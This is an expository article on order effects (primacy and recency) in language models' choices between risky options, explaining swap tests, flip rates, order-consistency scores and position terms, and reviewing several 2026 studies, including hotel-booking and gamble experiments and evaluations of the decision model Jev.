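# Primacy and recency effects in language-model decisions under risk

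## What order effects are and how they are measured in risky choices

An order effect is a change in a judgement or choice caused by the order in which the same material is presented. Psychologists have documented order effects in people since the nineteenth century, first in memory for lists and later in impressions of character and in choice. Large language models also show them, including when they choose between risky options.

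Suppose a user asks a model to choose between a 50% chance of $200 (otherwise nothing) and a sure $90, listing the gamble first. Over a hundred repetitions, the model picks the gamble 82 times. When the user swaps the order of the options and changes nothing else, the model picks the gamble only 38 times. These figures are illustrative, but models do behave this way. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) showed pairs of investment portfolios to seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), then showed each pair again in the opposite order. When the two portfolios were about equally attractive, the models chose the same position both times in 42% of pairs, regardless of which portfolio was there.

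A *prospect* is an option described by its possible payoffs and their probabilities. Its *expected value* is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × $200 + 0.5 × $0 = $100, and the sure thing, a prospect with a single payoff, has one of $90. A cautious person may reasonably take the $90 despite its lower expected value, but it would be odd to take the $90 in one layout and the gamble in the other.

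In economics, a decision is *under risk* when the chooser knows the probabilities, as here, and *under uncertainty* when the chooser doesn't. Hiring an applicant is a decision under uncertainty, since nobody can state the odds that the applicant will do well. In a related type, the *decision from experience*, the chooser sees what an option paid in the past and has to work out the odds from that.

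The terms *primacy* and *recency* come from memory research. When people try to recall a list they have heard, they do best on the first few and last few items and worst on the middle. One common explanation is that people rehearse the early items more and still have the last ones in working memory. Research on choice uses the terms more loosely. A primacy effect is extra weight for whatever comes first, or a tendency to choose it, and a recency effect is the same for whatever comes last. A language model comparing two short lines of text has both in its prompt when it answers, so the explanation for human recall may not apply to it.

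### Three kinds of order

*Option order* is the sequence in which the prompt lists the alternatives, such as the gamble before the sure $90 or after it. *Evidence order* is the sequence of facts or arguments about one case, such as a loan file that opens with a missed payment and closes with a pay rise, or the reverse. *Outcome order* is the sequence in which the chooser saw an option's past payoffs. For example, a slot machine that paid $100, $100, $0, $0 and one that paid $0, $0, $100, $100 have the same payoffs in a different order.

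"Recency" means something different in each of these tasks. In a list of options, it means a tendency to choose the last one, whatever it offers. In a loan file, it means giving extra weight to the last fact, which helps the applicant if that fact is a pay rise and hurts if it is a missed payment. With the slot machines, it means giving extra weight to the latest payoffs, which makes the machine with the late wins look better even if the prompt mentions it first. A model could show any one of these effects without the others, so readers can learn little from a finding that a model "has a recency bias" unless they know whether the sequence was made up of options, facts or payoffs.

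A single prompt can also involve both option order and outcome order. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave models some prospects as explicit odds and others as histories of 20 or 100 past payoffs, with one history under "Option A" and another under "Option B". Swapping the two histories changes option order, while shuffling the payoffs within one history would change outcome order. The paper's order score comes from swapping the options, so it measures option order even when the prospects are presented as histories.

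### When order should make no difference

A consistent chooser ranks prospects only by their payoffs and probabilities, so the order in which they are listed does not affect the ranking. This requirement is much weaker than maximising expected value. People who hate risk, love it or overrate small probabilities can all meet it, as long as they make the same choice in either order. If the order does change the choice, whoever writes the list has some control over what is chosen, and in a shop or marketplace that may be the seller.

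When two options are equally good, always choosing the first doesn't make the outcome worse. Buchanan and Foster tested this case with menus that listed the same portfolio twice. Several models, including Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, put nearly all their probability on one slot. Buchanan and Foster point out that this has no economic consequence, because the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way.

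*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that order effects are how language models express indifference when the format forces them to choose. On this reading, a model that answers "A" in both orders values the two options about equally. The evidence is that a statistical model of preferences predicts new choices better if it averages each pair over both orders. This is only weak evidence of indifference, because averaging would also help if the language model had a firm preference and the order of the options interfered with it. The indifference reading also requires the two options to be close in value, which has to be checked empirically. A model whose choice changes with the order is plausibly indifferent if the options are $1 apart, but much less plausibly so if they are $50 apart.

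Using order is reasonable when it carries information. Search engines put the results they rate best at the top, so it makes sense for a reader to start there. In a loan file the sequence may be the chronology of events, and with a slot machine whose odds drift over time, the latest payoffs are the better guide. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) shows how this can confound an experiment. AI agents and human participants evaluated lists of titles, and in the strong-influence condition the popular titles were listed higher. Anyone who picked the top title there might have been following the crowd or might have favored the top position. To isolate position bias, the experimenters used the condition in which agents judged independently and the order was random. Most of the models showed little position bias there, and less than the human participants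 did.

Tests of order effects in risky choice therefore randomise or reverse the list and give the model no reason to think the order means anything.

### The swap test, the flip rate and order consistency

The basic tool is the *swap test*, which compares a model's answers to the same question with the options in their original and reversed order. Buchanan and Foster's version gives the expected return and standard deviation of two portfolios, labelled A and B, and has the model reply with a single letter. The mirrored prompt swaps the two portfolios but keeps the labels in place, so the model's letter must change if its choice depends only on the portfolios.

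If two portfolios swap places and the model answers "A" both times, it has chosen a different portfolio each time, though this is easy to mistake for consistency. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, therefore count changes by content and not by letter. Their *flip rate* is the share of questions for which the chosen content changes when the order does. They work with multiple-choice exams, and for a question with four options they rotate the list (ABCD, DABC and so on) until each option has appeared once in every position. This uses four of the 24 possible orderings. Running the rest could only add flips, so the flip rate over rotations is a lower bound on the rate over all orderings. With two options, the rotations cover both possible orders, so the two rates are the same.

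Chance is a bigger problem. Models usually draw their answers at random from a set of probabilities, so the same question in the same order can get different answers. The earlier model picks the gamble 82% of the time in one layout and 38% in the other. If a tester asks once in each layout, the two choices will differ about 58% of the time. Most of that disagreement would occur by chance anyway, since a model that ignored the layout and picked the gamble 62% of the time in both would give differing choices 47% of the time.

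There are two ways round this. Ok and colleagues read the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters and take the most probable one, which removes the dice. Ge and colleagues repeat each question ten times in each layout and compare the frequencies. From these they compute *order consistency*:

order consistency = 1 − (1/|X|) × Σ ( max p − min p )

X is the set of test questions, |X| is the number of questions, and the sum runs over all of them. For each question, p is the share of repetitions in which the model picks a reference prospect fixed in advance. The maximum and minimum are over the orderings of that question. With two orderings, the bracket is the gap between the two shares, and order consistency is one minus the average gap. A score of 1 means that order has no effect. For the gamble and the sure $90, the gap is 0.82 − 0.38 = 0.44, so order consistency for that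 pair is 0.56. Ge and colleagues found that conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning, were far more order-sensitive on this score than reasoning models, which work through a problem at length first.

Repetition doesn't eliminate chance. If a model picks each prospect with probability one half regardless of order, its choices will rarely split the same way in both layouts, so its expected score is below 1. It is about 0.82 with ten repetitions per layout and about 0.92 with fifty. The shortfall is much smaller for a model that nearly always gives the same answer, and Ge and colleagues report that going from ten to fifty samples made little qualitative difference to their results. For a model whose answers vary, a score somewhat below 1 shouldn't count as an order effect on its own.

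Neither number shows whether a model favors the first or the last option. A second model that picked the gamble 38% of the time when it came first and 82% of the time when it came last would have a recency effect, while the first model has a primacy effect. Both would score 0.56, because the score depends only on the gap between the largest and smallest shares, which is 0.44 for each. A flip rate doesn't record the direction of the effect either.

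To find the direction of an order effect, a tester has to count how often the model picks the first-listed option. Ok and colleagues derive the exact relation between that count and the flip rate when every option appears equally often in every position. A question whose answer doesn't flip adds equally to the count for each position, so any imbalance has to come from the questions that flip. Suppose a model flips on 40% of two-option questions. If it always picks the first option when it flips, 70% of all its answers will be the first-listed option. If it always picks the last, 30% will be. If half its flips go each way, the share is exactly 50%, and a tester who looked only at that share would conclude that order had no effect, even though it determined the answer to 40% of the questions.

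Published studies report both figures, and the two do diverge. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses 27 runs in which older models chose between two texts. The share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11%, for GPT-3.5 judging film summaries, to 92%, for Llama 3.1 70B judging product descriptions. The share of items decided by position ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. Some newer models still show order effects. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked four newer models which of two attributes a future update should improve, and reported position bias and the swap rate separately. Order had almost no effect on GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B, but Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed the winner on nearly half of the pairs that had a clear one. None of these were risky choices, so the results aren't direct evidence about gambles, but they show how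 much models from the same year can differ.

### Place or letter

In most of these prompts, the first option is also labelled "Option A", so a model that favours it might be responding to its place or its letter. An ordinary swap test can't separate these effects, because exchanging the contents changes both the place and the letter of each prospect. Strictly speaking, *position bias* is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, whatever its content or label.

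Separating the effect of position from the effect of the letter takes four prompts instead of the swap test's two. The tester varies the gamble's position and its letter independently, so some prompts list "Option B" above "Option A". The table shows how often two hypothetical models would choose the gamble, one that responds to position and one that responds to the letter.

| | Gamble first, labelled A | Gamble first, labelled B | Gamble last, labelled A | Gamble last, labelled B |
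|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that favours the first place | 82% | 82% | 38% | 38% |
| Model that favours the letter A | 82% | 38% | 82% | 38% |

The ordinary swap test sees only the outer two columns, where the models are identical. The inner two tell them apart.

Another approach is to replace the letters with random labels. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents each pair in both orders under randomised made-up identifiers, so that no label appears in one position often enough to matter. Buchanan and Foster tried randomly selected labels on their portfolios and found no meaningful difference in the results. If a preference for the letter A had caused their position effects, the effects should have changed, so this finding suggests that position was the cause, but they report it only in a footnote, without figures. In Ok and colleagues' exam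 questions, the letter A always comes first. The answers that flip lean strongly towards the letters that the model favours in general, but this could reflect either letter or position, because each letter always appears in the same position.

### A choice model with a position term

A flip rate or a consistency score describes one set of questions. To predict what a model will do with a new pair of prospects, and to put a price on being first, one needs a model of the choice itself. The simplest useful one is

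log-odds of the first-listed option = β × (its expected value − the other's expected value) + b

The odds of an option are the probability that the model picks it divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of being picked, 1 means about 73%, and −1 about 27%. The coefficient β measures how strongly the model responds to a dollar of expected value. The constant b, the *position term*, is the amount added to the first-listed option's log-odds because of its position, and it is negative if the model favours the last option.

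Economists have used equations of this form to approximate human choices since the 1970s. Buchanan and Foster show that the form is better justified for language models. Before a model emits a token (a word or piece of a word, here a single letter), it computes a score for every possible token and turns the scores into probabilities by a fixed rule. Under this rule, the log-odds of "A" against "B" equal the difference between their scores divided by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Researchers can therefore calculate the log-odds from a single pass through an open-weight model, while for closed models they estimate them from repeated answers. The equation also assumes that the difference in scores is a straight-line function of expected value, plus a constant, and this assumption can be false.

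In this example, β = 0.05 per dollar, b = 1, the gamble is worth $100 and the sure thing is worth $90. With the gamble first, the log-odds of choosing it are 0.05 × 10 + 1 = 1.5, a probability of 82%. With the sure thing first, the log-odds of choosing the sure thing are 0.05 × (−10) + 1 = 0.5, a probability of 62%, which leaves 38% for the gamble. The 82% and 38% match the percentages given at the start.

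Dividing b by β gives the advantage of being listed first in dollars: 1 / 0.05 = $20. Moving an option from last to first shifts the comparison by $40, because the option gains this advantage and its rival loses it. If the two options' values are within $20 of each other, whichever is listed first is more likely to be chosen, so swapping the order reverses the preference. If the values differ by more than $20, the higher-valued option is more likely to be chosen in either order, though its probability still depends on its position. The following examples keep the gamble fixed and vary the sure amount.

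| Sure amount | Gamble's advantage | Gamble chosen when first | Gamble chosen when last | Order consistency | Favourite reverses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | 73% | 27% | 0.54 | yes |
| $90 | $10 | 82% | 38% | 0.56 | yes |
| $75 | $25 | 90% | 56% | 0.66 | no |
| $20 | $80 | 99% | 95% | 0.96 | no |

All four rows describe one model with one fixed position term. A tester who asked only questions like the last would report almost no order effects, while one who asked only near-ties would report a serious problem. Consistency scores from different question sets are therefore hard to compare. A flip rate based on the most probable answer would also miss the order effect in the $75 row, where moving the gamble down a line makes the model choose it a third less often.

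Buchanan and Foster's portfolio results fit the general pattern. Position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. It decided 14% of those in which the higher return came with higher risk and, as noted above, 42% of those in which the two portfolios had equal estimated worth.

The swap test also gives b directly. In the example, the log-odds of choosing the first-listed option are 1.5 in one layout and 0.5 in the other. Their average, 1, is b, and half their difference, 0.5, is the part due to value. This works because swapping the options reverses the sign of the value difference and leaves the position term unchanged. It also means that b doesn't depend on how value is measured. A risk-averse model may value the gamble well below $100, and the average is still b. The price of a place, b/β, does depend on the measure of value,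 because β does. Buchanan and Foster use expected return minus a penalty for risk instead of the plain expected value in the equation above.

Ranking models by the position term b alone is misleading, because models also differ in how strongly they respond to returns. Buchanan and Foster estimate b at 1.38 for Qwen 3 14B and only 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama also responds very weakly to returns, at 0.039 per percentage point against 0.63 for Qwen. Relative to returns, position therefore affects Llama's choices more. Dividing b by the response to returns, with the risk penalty held fixed, shows that being listed first has the same effect as about 4.5 percentage points of extra annual return for Llama and about 2.2 for Qwen.

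The position constant can also depend on the menus used to estimate it. With menus chosen for statistical efficiency, Buchanan and Foster's estimate for Qwen 3 8B was +0.30, a lean towards the first option. With menus drawn at random from the same grid of portfolios, it was about −0.97, a fairly strong lean towards the last. Ten random draws gave nearly the same negative number, so the change of sign isn't noise. Buchanan and Foster advise reading any single estimate as an average over the menus that produced it. The sign did not change for the other six models.

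### Position constants in a hotel-booking experiment

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, estimated such a constant in a setting closer to everyday use. The language model acts as an assistant that books a hotel room in Hong Kong for a user. Each of 240 questions offers two rooms, "Scenario A" and "Scenario B", which differ in view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price (HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night). The researchers fitted a choice model from the same family as the one above, with a coefficient for each attribute and a constant for the room listed second. They then swapped the two rooms in every question and repeated the whole procedure.

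The study's constant is for the second-listed room, so its sign must be reversed to match b. The sums of money below are calculated from the study's coefficients. Prices were standardised, with one standard deviation equal to about HK$566, so the value of being listed first is b divided by the absolute value of the price coefficient, multiplied by HK$566.

| Model | b, original order | b, rooms exchanged | Worth of first place, original order | Worth of first place, rooms exchanged |
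|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.98 | 1.93 | HK$960 | HK$660 |
| GPT-4o | −0.12 | −0.83 | −HK$20 | −HK$130 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2.42 | 2.89 | HK$100 | HK$150 |

If the rooms under "Scenario A" had happened to be nicer in some way that the attributes missed, b would have changed sign in the second run, when the rooms swapped places. It kept its sign for all three models. GPT-4o leaned towards the second room, but its constant was statistically indistinguishable from zero in the original order.

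Gemini-3.1-Pro has the largest constant for first place, but it reacts so strongly to room prices that a small discount on the other room cancels the advantage. For Llama 3.3 70B, being first was worth more than a harbour view, which Reusens and colleagues estimated was worth HK$511 to the model in the original order and HK$193 with the rooms exchanged.

These choices are between rooms with known features and involve no risk, so the method can be applied to risky prospects but the sums can't. The experiment also can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter, because Scenario A always comes first.

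Reusens and colleagues also tested four smaller models but left them out of the main results, partly because these models so often chose the first room regardless of what it offered. Llama 3.2 3B chose the first room every time. When a model does this, b has no finite value, and we can't infer from its choices how much it would pay for a view.

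## Choosing between described gambles when their order is swapped

Ge and colleagues ran the swap test on 20 language models using risky options, and gave the same options to 360 people in the United States. Fourteen of the models were finished systems, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several small open-weight models. The other six were intermediate training snapshots of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

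The whole study rests on three pairs of prospects:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Pair 1 is a near-tie by any measure, since its expected values differ by about 1%. Pair 3 is a near-tie only in absolute terms. Its expected values differ by 0.10, which is an eighth of the higher value, the same proportion as in pair 2.

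Each pair also came in a loss frame, where the chooser could lose the amounts instead of winning them. This reverses the ranking, so a chooser who maximises expected value takes A, A and B when the amounts are gains, and B, B and A when they are losses.

Ge and colleagues asked each of the six questions in both orders and with three different instructions: reply with the letter only, add one brief sentence of explanation, or add a brief mathematical explanation. They asked every version ten times. Eight histories of past payoffs per question brought the total to 324 versions per model. "Option A" always appeared above "Option B", so the experiment can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter.

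### Reasoning models and conversational models

The reasoning models GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 made nearly the same choices whichever order the gambles were in. Order strongly affected the choices of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues class as conversational. The open-weight models generally showed the same difference between reasoning and conversational models.

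Ge and colleagues show the order-consistency scores in heatmaps and discuss them only in words, so the text has no average for either group. They also don't report whether the conversational models favoured the first option or the last, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

The models' choices show the same two groups. Correlations with the choices of an expected-value maximiser were between 0.86 and 1 for the reasoning models and below 0.5 for the conversational models. Calculating both expected values and choosing the larger gives the same answer in either order, even on pair 1, where the values differ by 0.36. A chooser that instead treats both gambles as about a one-third chance of about 100 has much less basis for choosing between them.

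Chance is unlikely to be the main explanation for the gap. It lowers the score of a less decisive model, and the conversational models were generally less decisive, but the division between the groups remained when Ge and colleagues simulated 1,000 new datasets from the observed choice rates.

People were closer to the reasoning models in how little order affected them, but they were not maximising expected value. Their choices correlated with it at only 0.14, which Ge and colleagues attribute to their selection of prospects that bring out departures from expected value. Whatever the reason, a group can be fairly insensitive to order without calculating expected value.

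However, the human score may make individuals look less affected by order than they are. Ge and colleagues pool the 360 people and compare the shares choosing each prospect. If one person always took the first option and another always took the last, swapping the order would reverse both choices and leave the overall share at 50%. A model's ten answers all come from one system, so its leanings are less likely to cancel out. A fairer comparison would give each person both orders and count the reversals.

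Histories make up 288 of the 324 versions, so a score that weights all versions equally mostly reflects histories. Ge and colleagues also publish separate heatmaps for described prospects. People became more decisive but less consistent, by at least 6%, when histories replaced the descriptions. None of the models showed both changes.

### Evidence on mathematical training

Three pairs of open-weight models, each with one version for conversation and another for mathematics or extended reasoning, provide a clue to the cause. Ge and colleagues fitted a form of prospect theory to each model's choices. In this standard psychological account of risky choice, people judge outcomes as gains or losses and distort probabilities.

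The fitted version replaces β in the choice model with two decisiveness coefficients, one for gains and one for losses. The researchers allowed values from 0.01, at which a model chooses essentially at random, to 1,000, at which it nearly always takes the option with the higher value under the fitted theory. The figures below are for described prospects.

| Model | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses | Correlation of fitted and actual choices |
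|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 | 403 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 726 | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 215 | 121 | 0.73 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

The reasoning version is more decisive and more predictable in all three pairs. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups.

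Order may be partly responsible for these low coefficients, though they don't measure its effect directly. The fitted theory has no position term. If a model always picked the first-listed option, it would pick each prospect half the time across the two orders. The best fit would then be random choice, even though the model's answer to any particular prompt would be predictable. GPT-4.1 may be an example. Its decisiveness for losses is also 0.01, and Ge and colleagues describe it as essentially random there. But they found all the models rather decisive when they measured decisiveness within each version of a question. Order could explain this difference, as could the three explanation instructions, but the paper tests neither possibility.

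Snapshots of Olmo-3-7B-Think taken during training show that it already behaved like a reasoning model after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Later stages of training changed its behavior little with described prospects.

The conversational Olmo's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned reasoning version, yet it still chose like a conversational model. So the reasoning training can't be sufficient by itself. Perhaps the later conversational training undid its effect, or perhaps what matters is the long reasoning that a reasoning model produces before it answers. The paired models differ in both their training and their use of long reasoning, so testing one model with extended reasoning switched on and off would better separate the two explanations.

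Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models' choices closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often did worse. The models were told to give a letter "plus" an explanation, so a conversational model may well have chosen a letter before doing any mathematics. Ge and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they didn't vary whether the letter or the explanation came first.

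Three pairs of prospects are also very few for measuring an order effect. A model that completely reversed its choice on pair 1 in both frames and ignored order on the other two pairs would have an order consistency of 0.67 for described prospects. A model with a moderate order effect on every pair could get the same score, but it would be much more worrying, because order would also affect its choices with 500 at stake. The differences in value are too few, and on scales too far apart, to estimate how large a difference would offset the effect of being listed first. The study is good evidence that the two kinds of model differ, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for a new pair of gambles.

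### Jev's lean changes with the task

Jev, a commercial system from TypeSafe AI, fits neither group. It doesn't generate text. A developer sends it a situation and a list of options, and in a single pass it returns a probability for each option and chooses the most probable one. We call this kind of system a one-pass decision model. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev classic problems from the psychology of judgement. When a problem had a list of options, they tested both orders, usually with 250 calls per order.

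One problem tests for zero-risk bias, the tendency to prefer eliminating one risk completely even when another option would prevent more harm. In the researchers' edited version, two programs cost the same, but one eliminates a risk entirely and the other reduces total harm more. Jev showed a large recency effect, choosing the program that prevented more harm in 99.6% of calls when it came last and in 65.6% when it came first.

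Jev's probabilities shifted much less than its choices. On average, it gave the better program a probability of 66.8% when that program came last and 53.0% when it came first, a difference of 14 points, compared with 34 points for choices. The difference in choices was larger because Jev always picks the option with the higher probability, and its output varies slightly between identical calls. This variation almost never changes the choice when the average is 67%, but it often does at 53%, where the two programs are nearly tied.

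In the disease problem, the option listed first had the advantage instead. This test of framing from Tversky and Kahneman offers a choice between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The loss version describes the same outcomes as deaths. In the original human study, 72% chose the certain option under the gain wording and 22% under the loss wording. Jev always chose the certain option under the gain wording. Under the loss wording, it chose the gamble in 15 of 250 calls when the gamble came first and never when it came second.

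Here too, the order mattered only when the two options were nearly tied. Jev returns a confidence figure, which for two options is twice the higher probability minus one. This figure was about 90% under the gain wording, which puts the probability of the certain option at about 95%. Under the loss wording it fell to between 16% and 25%, which puts that probability at roughly 58% to 63%. The wording accounted for most of the shift toward the gamble, and listing the gamble first then led Jev to choose it in 6% of calls. In an edited version of the problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 calls, regardless of wording or order.

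Options also benefited from being listed first in the conjunction tasks, which ask for a judgement of probability rather than a choice between gambles. In these tasks, the question is whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. The combination can't be more likely than the occupation alone, but people often choose it. Jev answered the original problem correctly in all 500 calls and an edited version incorrectly in all 500. Order changed none of these choices, but in both versions the correct answer had a higher probability when it came first.

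The method given earlier can be used to estimate the position term b for several of these tasks from the average probabilities that Imperatrice and colleagues report. The results are approximate because the log-odds of an average probability aren't quite the average of the log-odds. The table includes a sunk-cost task, which tests whether money already spent on a project makes Jev more willing to invest further.

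| Task | Option | Probability when first | Probability when last | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero risk, edited | Prevent more harm | 53.0% | 66.8% | −0.29 |
| Sunk cost, original | Invest more | 5.9% | 7.1% | −0.10 |
| Sunk cost, edited | Invest more | 9.4% | 9.2% | +0.01 |
| Conjunction, edited | Occupation only | 2.9% | 2.2% | +0.13 |
| Conjunction, original | Occupation only | 93.6% | 86.5% | +0.41 |

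The original conjunction problem has the largest position term in the table, even though order changed no choices there. The zero-risk task has a smaller position term, but its choices shifted by 34 points when the order was swapped. Ranking the two tasks by the number of changed choices would therefore wrongly put the zero-risk task first.

Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more conjunction problems, with different subjects, wording and languages. Jev was right 52.3% of the time when the correct answer came first and 39.8% when it came second, so it chose the first-listed answer in about 56% of calls. It was always right on eleven of the problems and always wrong on nine. On two others, it was always right in one order and always wrong in the other.

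So Jev shows a primacy effect in some tasks and a recency effect in others, and it is unclear why. Except for the conjunction problems, each kind of task had only one original and one edited version, so the wording of a single scenario could explain the effect. Repeating the calls hundreds of times makes the result for that scenario more precise, but doesn't show whether it holds for other scenarios.

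A larger experiment also found a lean that varied with the material. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had Jev sort 2,500 short texts, giving it the correct label and the strongest wrong one in both orders for each text. Averaged over all the texts in a dataset, putting the correct label first changed its probability by less than one percentage point. On contested texts, where both labels had received at least 5% in an earlier run, the lean towards the first label was −0.04 and +0.06 in log-odds for two collections of user requests. For news articles it was −0.26, a modest lean towards the last label.

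### Unchanged accuracy can hide changed answers

Another evaluation of Jev seems to contradict these findings. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) gave Jev 2,207 calculation-heavy questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. They then moved every answer to a different letter and asked again. Jev's accuracy was 94.3% both times. Accuracy also barely changed for two open-weight models, from 74.7% to 74.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 54.6% to 55.1% for Gemma-4-E4B.

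Deußer and colleagues used accuracy to test whether Jev had memorised the positions of the right answers, and it suits that purpose. It is a poor measure of order effects, because changes from right to wrong can offset changes from wrong to right. Accuracy does limit how many answers can have changed. Each question has only one correct answer, so a model that changes its answer must be wrong in at least one version. Jev was wrong on 5.7% of questions in each version, so it can have changed at most 11.4% of its answers. For Gemma the limit is 90%, which is too high to be informative.

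Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, reversed the list of answers on 1,700 hard exam questions, mostly at graduate level. Jev 1.14 changed 409 of its answers, or 24%, but its accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. Of the changed answers, 113 went from right to wrong, 120 from wrong to right, and 176 from one wrong option to another.

Some of those changes would have happened without reordering, because Jev doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Song and colleagues measured this by sending each question eight times in the same order and eight times in different orders. Jev 1.13 gave the same answer all eight times for 84.9% of questions when the order was fixed and for 59.1% when it varied. The difference of about 26 percentage points is associated with reordering. For six generative models, including GPT-6.1-sol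 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the corresponding difference was between 2 and 7 points.

Jev's answers were less stable on harder questions. In one of the exams, it changed its answer at least once over the eight presentations on about 30% of the easy questions and more than 60% of the hard ones. If a hard question leaves several answers looking about equally good, this fits the pattern in gambles, where order matters most when the options are close in value. The MMLU questions were easy for Jev by comparison.

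The difficulty of the material probably also explains Jev's much more favourable result in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026), which compared it with Laya, an open-weight one-pass decision model, on choices that software agents make, such as which tool to call. Reversing the options changed 1.8% of Jev's decisions and 30.3% of Laya's. Little of either figure is due to chance, because when Li repeated 420 cases unaltered, Jev changed only one answer and Laya changed none. Jev was nearly perfect at choosing among tools, so few of those decisions were close.

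One of Li's tasks was to decide whether to send a request to a cheap language model or a strong one. Laya answered "cheap" for 58.5% of requests in the original order and 82.3% in the reverse order. It therefore favoured "cheap" in both orders, though position changed the rate by 24 percentage points. Li's conclusion that Laya's preference follows position and not content is too strong. If only position mattered, Laya would choose each position at the same rate in both orders, and the two "cheap" percentages would add up to 100 instead of 141. Neither system did better than chance on this task, so the order was influencing a decision that Laya had no good basis for making.

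The order of the options seems to have almost no effect on Jev's tool calls, but it clearly affects Jev's answers on hard exams and the edited zero-risk task. The low flip rate on tool calls is only weak evidence that order won't affect risky choices, because those are often close. Experimenters choose the amounts so that reasonable people will disagree.

### How order can look like an attitude to risk

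Researchers often measure risk preference by offering a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, then varying the sure amount until the chooser is equally likely to take either. That amount is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*. The chooser is risk-averse if the certainty equivalent is below the gamble's expected value and risk-seeking if it is above. If the options always appear in the same order, a position bias distorts the estimated certainty equivalent.

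The model from the earlier example, with β = 0.05 per dollar and b = 1, is risk-neutral by construction and values a 50% chance of $200 at exactly $100. The table shows how often it picks the gamble as the sure amount changes.

| Sure amount | Gamble chosen when sure amount is first | Gamble chosen when gamble is first | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 62% | 92% | 77% |
| $80 | 50% | 88% | 69% |
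| $90 | 38% | 82% | 60% |
| $100 | 27% | 73% | 50% |
| $110 | 18% | 62% | 40% |
| $120 | 12% | 50% | 31% |

Presentation order can make a risk-neutral model appear risk-averse or risk-seeking. In this example, coming first adds $20 to an option's measured value. If the sure amount always comes first, the 50% point is $80, and the model appears to give up $20 of expected value to avoid risk. If the gamble always comes first, the 50% point is $120, and the model appears risk-seeking. The two estimates differ by $40 because the $20 effect shifts them in opposite directions.

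The error is large by the standards of the field. Economists often summarise an attitude to risk by an exponent σ, valuing an amount x at x^σ. A σ of 1 is risk-neutral and a lower one is risk-averse. Solving 0.5 × 200^σ = 80^σ gives σ = 0.76 for the first experimenter, and replacing the 80 with 120 gives 1.36 for the second. Ge and colleagues' estimates of σ for seven frontier models with described prospects range from 0.79 to 0.93. They also allow for distorted probabilities, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a change of layout could shift an estimate by more than the full range across those models.

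Order can also imitate a framing effect. Suppose the gain version of a question puts the sure option first and the loss version puts the gamble first. In the gain version, the same risk-neutral model chooses between $90 for certain and a 50% chance of $200, and takes the sure option 62% of the time. In the loss version, it chooses between losing $90 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $200, and takes the sure option 38% of the time. This looks like the textbook human pattern of avoiding risk with gains and seeking it with losses. Without position bias, the model would take the sure option 38% of the time for gains and 62% for losses, because the gamble's expected value is $10 better than the sure option's for gains and $10 worse for losses.

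The remedy is to counterbalance the layouts by putting each option in each position equally often. In the table, the average of the two layouts crosses 50% at the correct value, $100. Averaging can't recover a preference that the position effect has overwhelmed, however. If b were 5 instead of 1, the model would take the gamble over a sure $70 almost every time when the gamble came first and about 3% of the time when it came last. The average is 51%, so the model looks indifferent, although it would take the gamble 82% of the time without the position term. A single layout would suggest a false risk attitude, while the average wrongly suggests that the model has none. The second error is usually less harmful, but only the separate figures for each layout reveal it.

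Ge and colleagues asked every question in both orders, as Imperatrice and colleagues did for Jev's choices and Buchanan and Foster did for their portfolios. The risk preferences in these studies therefore don't come from a fixed order.

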